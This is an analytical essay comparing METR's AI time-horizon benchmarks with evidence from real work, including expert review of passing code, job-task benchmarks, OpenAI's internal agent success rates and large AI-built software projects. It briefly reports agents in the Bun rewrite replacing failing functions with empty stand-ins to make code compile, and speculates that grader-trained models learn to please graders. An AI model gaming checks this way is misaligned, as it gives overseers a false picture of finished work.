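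One 56-minute METR task is to write a script that converts data by following correct examples. In a company, one of the examples might be wrong, a colleague might be changing the format that week, and the person who asked for the script might need a summary of the data instead. A program could still test the script, but a pass would not show that the script was usable.

This helps explain why systems that already did well on many difficult tests could not reliably do fairly low-skill office work, such as remote executive assistance. METR noted this gap when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An assistant's individual tasks are short and easy, but they depend on what other people want and on plans that keep changing.

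### Messiness

To see how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored each of their longer tasks (those from HCAST and RE-Bench) for "messiness". The score is the number of features a task has from a list of 16 that tend to make real work harder, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

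AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If that continued beyond the range METR tested, the success rate on a research paper with a messiness score of 9 would be about 47 percentage points lower than on an average METR task of the same length. This extends a rough relationship a long way, but it suggests that a 50% horizon on METR's tasks could mean very little for research papers.

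Witkin thinks METR's main result should have been how models did on the messier tasks. On the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. He is right that these tasks are closer to real work, and the figure would have made a much less dramatic headline. But the figure comes from models that are now almost two years old, and it shows only how well they did at the time.

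Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is the original evidence that messiness makes AI reach a given success rate later but doesn't slow its improvement. The tasks were at most moderately messy, though, and a program scored all of them.

### Code that passes its tests

Experts can check what automated tests miss by reviewing work that has already passed them. METR has done this twice with code. In 2025 it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the passing code, it found none that was fit to merge (add to the project) without further work. The code often did its main job but was badly written or lacked tests or documentation.

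In the second, larger study, in 2026, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed nearly 300 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions. Human contributors normally revise their work after criticism, but the agents had no chance to, so some of the rejected solutions may have needed only one round of comments to be accepted.

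Losing half the passes does more damage to a time horizon than it might seem. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon and a logistic curve with the slope of 0.41 calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose also that reviewers accept the same share of its passing work at every task length:

| Share of passing work accepted | Chance of usable work on a 40-hour task | Task length with a 50% chance of usable work |
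|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40 hours |
| 90% | 45% | 27 hours |
| 75% | 38% | 12 hours |
| 60% | 30% | 2.6 hours |
| 50% | 25% | None |

If reviewers accept only half of the work that passes the tests, an agent would have to pass every time to have a 50% chance of producing usable work, and it can't do that at any task length. The task length it can handle falls this steeply because tasks have to be much shorter to raise its success rate even a little.

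Most SWE-bench problems are short, and nobody knows whether reviewers would accept the same share of solutions to week-long tasks. Longer work gives them more to object to. But fixing it might take much less time than doing it from scratch, and a manager who gets a week's work for a day of corrections may not care that it was unusable as submitted.

Research is harder to judge than code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people may be hard on a rival version of their own paper. Still, the agents could run the experiments but didn't produce research that specialists would accept, and claims about "automating research" usually combine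 the two.

A score can also mislead when it measures exactly what people want. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that a person needs 16 hours for each 1% improvement, so these would have taken about 16 and 24 hours.

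The expert review was more favourable to the agents here. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were unoriginal, and he praised one of GPT-5.5's optimisations. Speed is nearly the only thing that matters in the contest, which may be why passing was a better sign that the work was usable.

### A banker's day

The most detailed comparison outside software comes from investment banking. A team from McGill University and Handshake AI, which recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI models, worked with about 500 current and former bankers to build a test called BankerToolBench. Its 100 tasks take a banker five hours on average and up to 21 hours. AI agents must search company files and market data and produce the spreadsheets, slides and memos that a junior banker would give to a supervisor.

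According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, the bankers considered none of the output ready to send to a client. They thought 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% a major rework, and that the other 27% was unusable. Yet 69% of the bankers said they would build on it. The same results could therefore be reported as showing that AI can't do a banker's job or that most bankers would use its work.

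The automatic scoring in this test was fairly good. An AI grader checked each piece of work against about 150 criteria written by bankers. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other (85%). The criteria covered much more of what the bankers wanted than software tests usually do. The agents therefore scored low because their work didn't meet the criteria, not because a lenient program and strict experts disagreed.

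The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 16% of the banking tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 9%. With the same slope of 0.41, METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 would imply a pass rate of about 63% on five-hour tasks. A 9% pass rate would imply a horizon of only about six minutes, 1/120 of METR's estimate. This calculation is crude because it treats every task as five hours long and uses a slope from another model and another kind of work. Bankers also know their job well, so their times are closer to those of METR's maintainers than its contractors, but even a tenfold adjustment for that would leave a large gap.

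### Why tests of real jobs disagree

Two of the best-known tests of AI on paid work give very different impressions. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Finance.ua's *GPT-5, Grok и Gemini не справились с реальными задачами фрилансеров* describes some of them: an interactive display of data from the World Happiness Report, a 3D animation to advertise earphones, and architectural plans for a house made from a shipping container. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). When the index launched in October 2025, the best system, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%.

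OpenAI launched GDPval a month earlier. It covers 44 occupations, and experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. At launch, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half the comparisons.

Much of the difference between 2.5% and nearly half comes from the tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has released a rival test, complains in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* that GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs. Finding that information is a large part of many jobs. A GDPval task also usually requires a single document or spreadsheet, while a Remote Labor Index project may need several kinds of media that work together. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the low Remote Labor Index scores partly on AI systems' weak visual skills and lack of long-term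 memory.

The standards differ too. A model can match a professional in GDPval with work that a client would send back, if the professional's work was no better. GDPval's judgments are also noisy, since human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a selected set of its tasks. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of that noise, but one expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence of its quality.

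Neither launch score describes current models. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain in points can't be compared with the original GDPval results, and it doesn't measure whether a client would accept the work.

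Newer tests make agents find the information themselves. Mercor's APEX-Agents uses questions from lawyers, consultants and bankers, and the answers are spread across messages, documents and spreadsheets. Geo News' *AI still unprepared to replace humans in office settings, study finds* (2026) reports that the best model scored 24% in January. In July, researchers at UC Berkeley tested agents on assignments from working professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a success rate of about one in four. The tests are different, so the similar scores don't mean that agents made no progress between January and July.

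AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has the tasks closest in length to the work in the forecasts. It simulates knowledge-work projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model when the test came out, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Those missed details are harder for a busy manager to spot than overlooked files.

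| Test | Best model reported | Score | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Manus | 2.5% | A reasonable client would accept the project |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | A correct answer |
| BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | 16% | The work reaches the test's pass mark |
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Fable 5 | 3% | The work meets every criterion |

Counting a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion understates the quality of the work. If a task had 150 independent criteria and an agent met each one 99% of the time, it would meet all of them on only 22% of tasks. Some criteria are trivial, and a person might also miss a few. If an agent scores 3%, its work on the other 97% of tasks may still be useful.

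Test designers also choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass can't track progress. A METR researcher says that METR, like most benchmark builders, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. New tests tend to start with low scores, which don't show how often agents would fail on ordinary work. This is probably also true of SemiAnalysis's GDPx, on which the best model completed 12% of the work in November 2026. Its tasks include analysing a simulated $880 million company takeover from about 2,000 files.

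In November 2026, Epoch AI took a more direct approach and tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the ECI. This was a small trial at one research organisation, which also set the standard, and a model can be a useful assistant without meeting the standard for an employee. But the trial tested the newest models, and it suggests that an index score should not be read as a level of professional ability.

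### METR's tests of judgment

Models did poorly on both judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update. One task was to design a new test for AI systems, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how an agent might pass without having the ability being tested. METR's researchers, who design such tests for a living, found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The other task was to score philosophical arguments, and models did this worse than people.

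Models have improved at designing tests, which is a hard kind of work. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that METR now rates some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". The finding that no design was useful is consistent with this only if METR's bar is lower than its standard for adopting a test. The improvement can't be converted into a doubling time, because the report gives only two verbal grades.

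The two tasks differ in how easily a program could score them. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, it used a collection of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. METR can compare a model's ratings with the existing ones, and a company could in principle train a model to match them. A newly designed test has no existing rating to compare against, and its value becomes clear only when somebody uses it, perhaps months later.

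The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said much more work is needed to understand such abilities. METR's researchers were well qualified to judge the work because it was in their own field, but there were few of them, and evaluation design is a small part of AI research.

### Other fields

When METR repeated its method on tests from other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter. A program can check the answers in both mathematics and software, though the two have little in common as occupations. Poor perception explains part of the gap in computer use.

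METR's 2025 follow-up also compared how fast the horizons were growing. Horizons for computer use were much shorter than those for software but had been growing about as fast. Horizons for self-driving cars had grown much more slowly. So a short horizon doesn't imply slow growth, but the software trend doesn't hold in every field.

Cybersecurity looks more like software. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. This fits the idea that growth is fastest where results are easy to check, since an attempt to break into a test system usually either works or doesn't. The report's result is good evidence for taking long time horizons on cyber tasks seriously, but weak evidence about management or design.

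The time horizon may not apply to some work. METR points to SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a fair guide to how long a job takes an engineer. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, there is no job length at which it crosses 50%. This is awkward for the measure because the jobs are software work. The METR researcher who raised the example says he doesn't know why it happens.

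### Whether usable work improves at the same rate

Someone who accepts all these gaps can still defend the forecasts. If the horizon for usable work is always a fixed fraction of the test horizon, it doubles just as often, and the gap only delays the date. If the test horizon is 100 times as long, the delay is 6.6 doublings, which is about two years at one doubling every 3.6 months or almost four years at one every seven months. At the faster rate, a forecast of a one-month horizon in April 2027 would become a forecast of usable month-long work in 2029, which may still be soon enough to matter to someone planning for the next decade.

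The fraction of passing work that reviewers accept can change. In the earlier table, if reviewers accepted 75% of an agent's passing work instead of 60%, its usable horizon would rise from 2.6 hours to 12 with no change in its test score. Usable work would then improve faster than the tests show. If reviewers accepted less of the work as tasks got longer, usable work would improve more slowly than the tests show.

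The messiness ratings and the growth in computer use both support a roughly constant gap, but both come from tasks that a program scored. They also mostly predate the recent period of faster growth, and the 2027 date for a one-month horizon depends on that faster pace. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress had not clearly sped up on a fourth test, which models take without external tools and which recent training has not focused on. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve nearly twice as fast as before, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a similar caveat from METR, that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

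Training could also widen the gap, because a model rewarded for high scores from an automatic grader may learn to get high scores rather than do usable work. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. This is one writer's impression, backed by mostly negative comments from other users, but it is what one would expect if training had this effect.

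Naam goes further and argues, from how agents do on tasks inside AI companies, that the gap is already growing. If he is right that it is growing, the delay has no fixed length. For example, if test horizons doubled every 3.6 months and usable horizons every seven, the gap between them would double about every seven and a half months. A 100-fold gap in late 2026 would be about 300-fold a year later, even though usable horizons would have more than tripled.

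## How agents do on the tasks that AI companies' researchers give them

Test designers can leave out vague requests, broken tools and impossible tasks. OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them, which can include all three. Google has published a similar measurement. Both cover AI research, the subject of the boldest forecasts.

### What OpenAI counted

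OpenAI published its first results in September 2026 and a longer update on 18 November. The tasks come from its staff's everyday use of coding agents. In the September figures, a "researcher" is anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The records for those figures cover most of these people's agent use.

For the September post, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels other agents' work, to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need for them. The same classifier presumably made these estimates.

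The September results counted a task as a success even if a researcher had intervened. In the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher might intervene to rescue the agent from a serious error, or only because they had changed their mind.

The November update gives success rates for agents working without help, as they do in METR's tests, which makes the comparison fairer. OpenAI estimates that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

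Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian account of the update.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
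| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

TechRadar reports that assignments which look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier missed such mistakes, the true success rates are lower.

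### The October horizon and the "research intern"

Two success rates are enough to draw a rough logistic curve like METR's. I assume that typical tasks in the shorter and longer groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. In October the odds of success were 46 to 54 (0.85) for the shorter group and 35 to 65 (0.54) for the longer. Doubling a task's length therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.63, close to the two thirds calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

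This curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 50% figure is close to the data, but the 80% figure is much less certain because it comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. In September, the best public models reportedly had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, 18 times as long.

OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern" that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also looks weaker on the October curve, which implies that an agent working alone has about a one-in-six chance of completing a three-day task (24 working hours).

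OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, though, and a human intern also needs help. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so agents could meet it by completing some three-day tasks with supervision. The claim is believable in that sense, but it doesn't mean that a researcher can hand over three days of work and expect to get it back finished.

Other evidence in the November update also suggests that agents are useful assistants that work on other people's ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers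 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. So agents can be very valuable to researchers even if they fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam bases his case against METR's chart on these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay he published on the day of METR's November update. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then uses the scores of the companies' models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate what their 80% horizons would be on METR's tasks. Those horizons are longer than his estimates for the companies' own tasks, 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

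The gaps he reports imply that he is comparing against horizons of about 6.2 hours for Google and 8.8 hours for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is reasonable, because METR reported a horizon of 40 hours at 50% success, which would mean about eight hours at 80% if the 50% horizon were five times as long, as it usually is. The gap would then be 30-fold. If the 50% horizon were 11 times as long, as it was for Opus 4.5, the gap would be only about 14-fold. His result therefore doesn't depend much on the ECI conversion, but it does depend on the shape of METR's curve at high success rates, which is hard to measure.

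Naam's figure of 16 minutes matches the 80% horizon calculated above from the two October success rates, but partly by coincidence. He had raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, while the calculation above doesn't adjust for these problems.

Google's nine-minute figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap at Google is growing or shrinking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the model card lists Argon as below both of the levels that Google would consider critical for a model's ability to automate or accelerate AI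 research.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's safety report meant. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may also choose tasks and estimate human time differently, so the difference between nine minutes and 16 is weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are better. But finding horizons of minutes at two companies supports Naam's argument more than finding them at one would.

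### What could account for a 33-fold gap

Part of the gap may come from whose time each organization counts, since METR's contractors were five to 18 times slower than its maintainers on a few small jobs. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's systems, a job that METR would rate at three hours might be a 20-minute job in OpenAI's data.

Naam estimates that familiarity makes a difference of up to tenfold, which he says is too small to explain the gap. But the effects of several causes can multiply, so if familiarity accounts for a factor of ten, the other causes need to account for a factor of only 3.3. Familiarity probably matters less on longer jobs, however. OpenAI's estimates may also describe a skilled outsider, in which case correcting for familiarity would be wrong.

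An employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent or an experienced employee needs to know how long it would take the employee. For that decision, a horizon measured in insiders' time is more useful than METR's, so the employer would not want to correct for this part of the gap.

Impossible and ambiguous tasks can also explain much of the gap with Naam's 8.8 hours. If a tenth of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave agents were impossible, dividing the October success rates by 0.9 gives the rates on the remaining tasks, and the 80% horizon rises from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon rises to 44 minutes, which cuts the gap to about 12-fold. The 80% horizon is this sensitive because an agent may fail only a fifth of tasks, and impossible tasks count toward that fifth.

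Naam says that uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. That is fair for the claim that a large gap exists, since even a 12-fold gap is large, but the uncertainty can change the gap's size by a factor of two or three. If the labels are right, at most 21% of the training-run monitoring tasks can have been impossible, because agents succeeded at 79% of them. The impossible share could be higher for other kinds of work.

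An agent's failure on an ambiguous task may still reflect a weakness in the agent, since a good colleague would ask what the request meant or work it out from what the team was trying to do. Removing every ambiguous task would therefore give agents credit for a skill they may lack. It would be better to give people a random sample of the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and measure how many they complete and how long they take.

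Errors in the labels would also shorten the 80% horizon. If the classifier sometimes mislabels successes and failures at random, short tasks look harder than they are and long tasks look easier. Mistakes in the estimated human times have a similar effect, because they mix long tasks in with short ones. Both kinds of error flatten the curve and move its 80% point towards shorter tasks. A classifier that marks too many failures as successes would instead make the horizon look longer than it is.

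The mix of work matters as much as any of this. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. On the October curve, a drop that large corresponds to a 39-fold increase in task length, though some of the difference may be because monitoring tasks are shorter. The same models could therefore have a very different horizon on a set of tasks with a different mix of work. METR's own horizons for software and for operating a computer by sight differ by at least as much.

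Random error in METR's measurements is too small to explain the gap. METR's error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, although they are wider for recent models. The gap probably comes from several ordinary differences between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Whatever the causes, an agent that often fails on a researcher's real requests still needs that researcher's attention.

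### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. But a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would become only about 2.2 times as long in those four months. A change in the mix of tasks or in how the classifier labels them could hide growth of that size, or make it appear when the models hadn't improved.

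The November success rates cover seven months, but they fit very different growth rates for the 80% horizon:

| Assumption | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's curve has its own slope | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same, but a fifth of tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| Both months' curves have the same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

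All three rows use the same four percentages, but the first supports Naam, while the last would mean that agents' performance on real work is keeping pace with their performance on METR's tests. On METR's data, a shared slope predicted results better than separate ones, which is some reason to prefer the last row, but real research tasks may behave differently. Success rates on tasks of ten minutes to an hour are a better guide than any of these curves, because agents succeed close to 80% of the time on tasks of that length.

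Impossible tasks can make progress look slow because they limit the success rate agents can reach. As agents approach that limit, they can improve only a little on short tasks but still a lot on long ones. The curve of success rate against task length gets flatter, and the 80% horizon hardly moves. This would happen even if the share of impossible tasks stayed the same.

The evidence for a widening gap is weaker at 50% success. In the fit with separate slopes, the time horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported but faster than the long-run trend of seven months.

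OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. It is unclear whether these changes make progress look faster or slower than it is. Researchers who trust a new model more may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its progress. They may also learn what agents do well and stop giving them other tasks, which would make progress look faster.

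OpenAI's September post reports that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time. But the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August also included technical help and monitoring training runs, the two in which agents succeed most often. Such shifts in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing the software that runs finished models, agents would succeed on 52% overall. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the success rate would rise to 63% without any change in the models.

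To settle this, OpenAI could run each new model on the same sample of past requests. Changes in the tasks would then no longer affect the results, though errors in judging which attempts succeeded still could.

### Replies to Naam

METR and AI Futures Project, the two groups Naam criticises most directly, had conceded part of his argument before he made it, and neither appears to have replied to him directly. METR had warned that time horizons vary widely between fields. Naam credits AI 2027 with saying that AI performance on real tasks might lag well behind performance on METR's. AI Futures Project had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons in August, three months before his essay.

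Others had noticed the problem when horizons were much shorter. When the best systems could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time, Epoch AI asked why they hadn't taken over more everyday work, since most emails take less than an hour to write. It thought people might be underusing AI, but that the systems' limitations mattered more. Naam quantifies the gap with data from inside the companies that know best how to use agents, where users' lack of skill or interest is a much less likely explanation.

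The strongest evidence against a widening gap is still METR's 2025 finding that AI was improving about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Todd concludes from this that AI is on track to handle messy work, but later. OpenAI's figures test that conclusion more directly because they come from newer models and real requests. They can't yet overturn it, because the result depends on the slope of the curve.

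The commentator Richard Hanania used Naam's chart in a dispute with a critic who had cited METR's trend and the ECI as evidence for very short timelines. Hanania considers AI a normal technology and prefers to judge it by market indicators. His use of the chart shows that the argument has spread, but he did not test the numbers.

People who expect rapid progress can also point to METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025. That finding is compatible with Naam's, because an index of test scores can rise faster while agents still fail many of the tasks that researchers give them, and a company can speed up its research with agents that need frequent help.

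### What the gap does to a forecast

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays fixed and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given task length on real work about 18 months later than on METR's tasks. They would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in mid-2029 on real work, compared with December 2027 on METR's tasks. If horizons double every seven months instead, the delay would be almost three years.

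The next table starts from the October horizons on OpenAI's tasks and calculates when each would reach a work month of 167 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| 50% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | July 2029 |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 6 months | September 2030 |
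| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The 2041 date is not reliable enough to use as a forecast, because it extends a very uncertain growth rate through more than nine doublings. A better estimate of that rate could move the date a decade earlier. But the growth rate clearly matters more than the size of the gap. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from 44 minutes instead of 16 would move the date up by only about five months.

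Even the earliest date is well over a year later than the April 2027 date from METR's tasks. All of these dates assume that the pattern in tasks of two to eight hours continues to 167 hours, far beyond what OpenAI's figures cover. Researchers rarely ask for a month of work in a single request, and when they do, they will probably want to see some results before the month is over.

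## Finished projects presented as months of work

In 2026, AI agents built several large pieces of software that, according to the people running the projects, would have taken humans months or years. Unlike the work described in forecasts, this software exists and people can run it. But how long humans would have taken is still an estimate, and every project relied on things people had already made.

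### Translating Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The code was for Bun, which Sumner created and Anthropic bought in December 2025. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage much of the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

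The agents had a complete working program to copy, and Sumner kept its structure, so each Zig file became a Rust file. They also had Bun's suite of about 60,000 tests, which could run on the Rust version without changes because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. He ran about 50 automated loops, called workflows, in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults and another corrected them. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing stage at about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and the agents spent most of the remaining time on some 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests.

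For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

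The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded. But the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. The team has also run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers with billions of generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

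Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed new code. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team and isn't a neutral judge. Sumner says that AI reviewers checked every line and that he read a lot of the code himself, but he can't have read most of it closely, since that would have meant about 92,000 lines a day. Kelley is right that code can pass the tests and still have bugs, as the 19 regressions show. For a translation, though, the fairer standard is whether it works at least as well as the original. The bug counts suggest that it does, although they include only bugs found so far.

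The work also continued after the 11 days, which ended when Sumner merged the Rust code into the main project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using the Rust version in mid-June. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who checked the project's release history, reported that the public could still get the new version only as a preview in mid-July (Willison, 2026).

### Building without source code to translate

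*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. A C compiler turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no internet access, though Opus had probably seen open-source compilers in training. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

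Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback the agents received. He found high-quality test suites for compilers, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on each change.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites and could build several well-known programs, including the database SQLite. But it could not handle one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors and left that stage to GCC, an established compiler. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces even with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and only partly succeeded. Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Still, the compiler can't yet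 replace GCC, so it would be wrong to compare the agents' two weeks of work with the decades of work behind GCC.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, turns projects like these into a repeatable test. An agent gets a program it can run, without the source code, along with the documentation and some example tests. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output, and about a third of the tests are hidden from it. Nobody helps during the run. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

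The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, according to a footnote, so they failed under MirrorCode's rule that requires a perfect score. The one fault is in a rarely used command.

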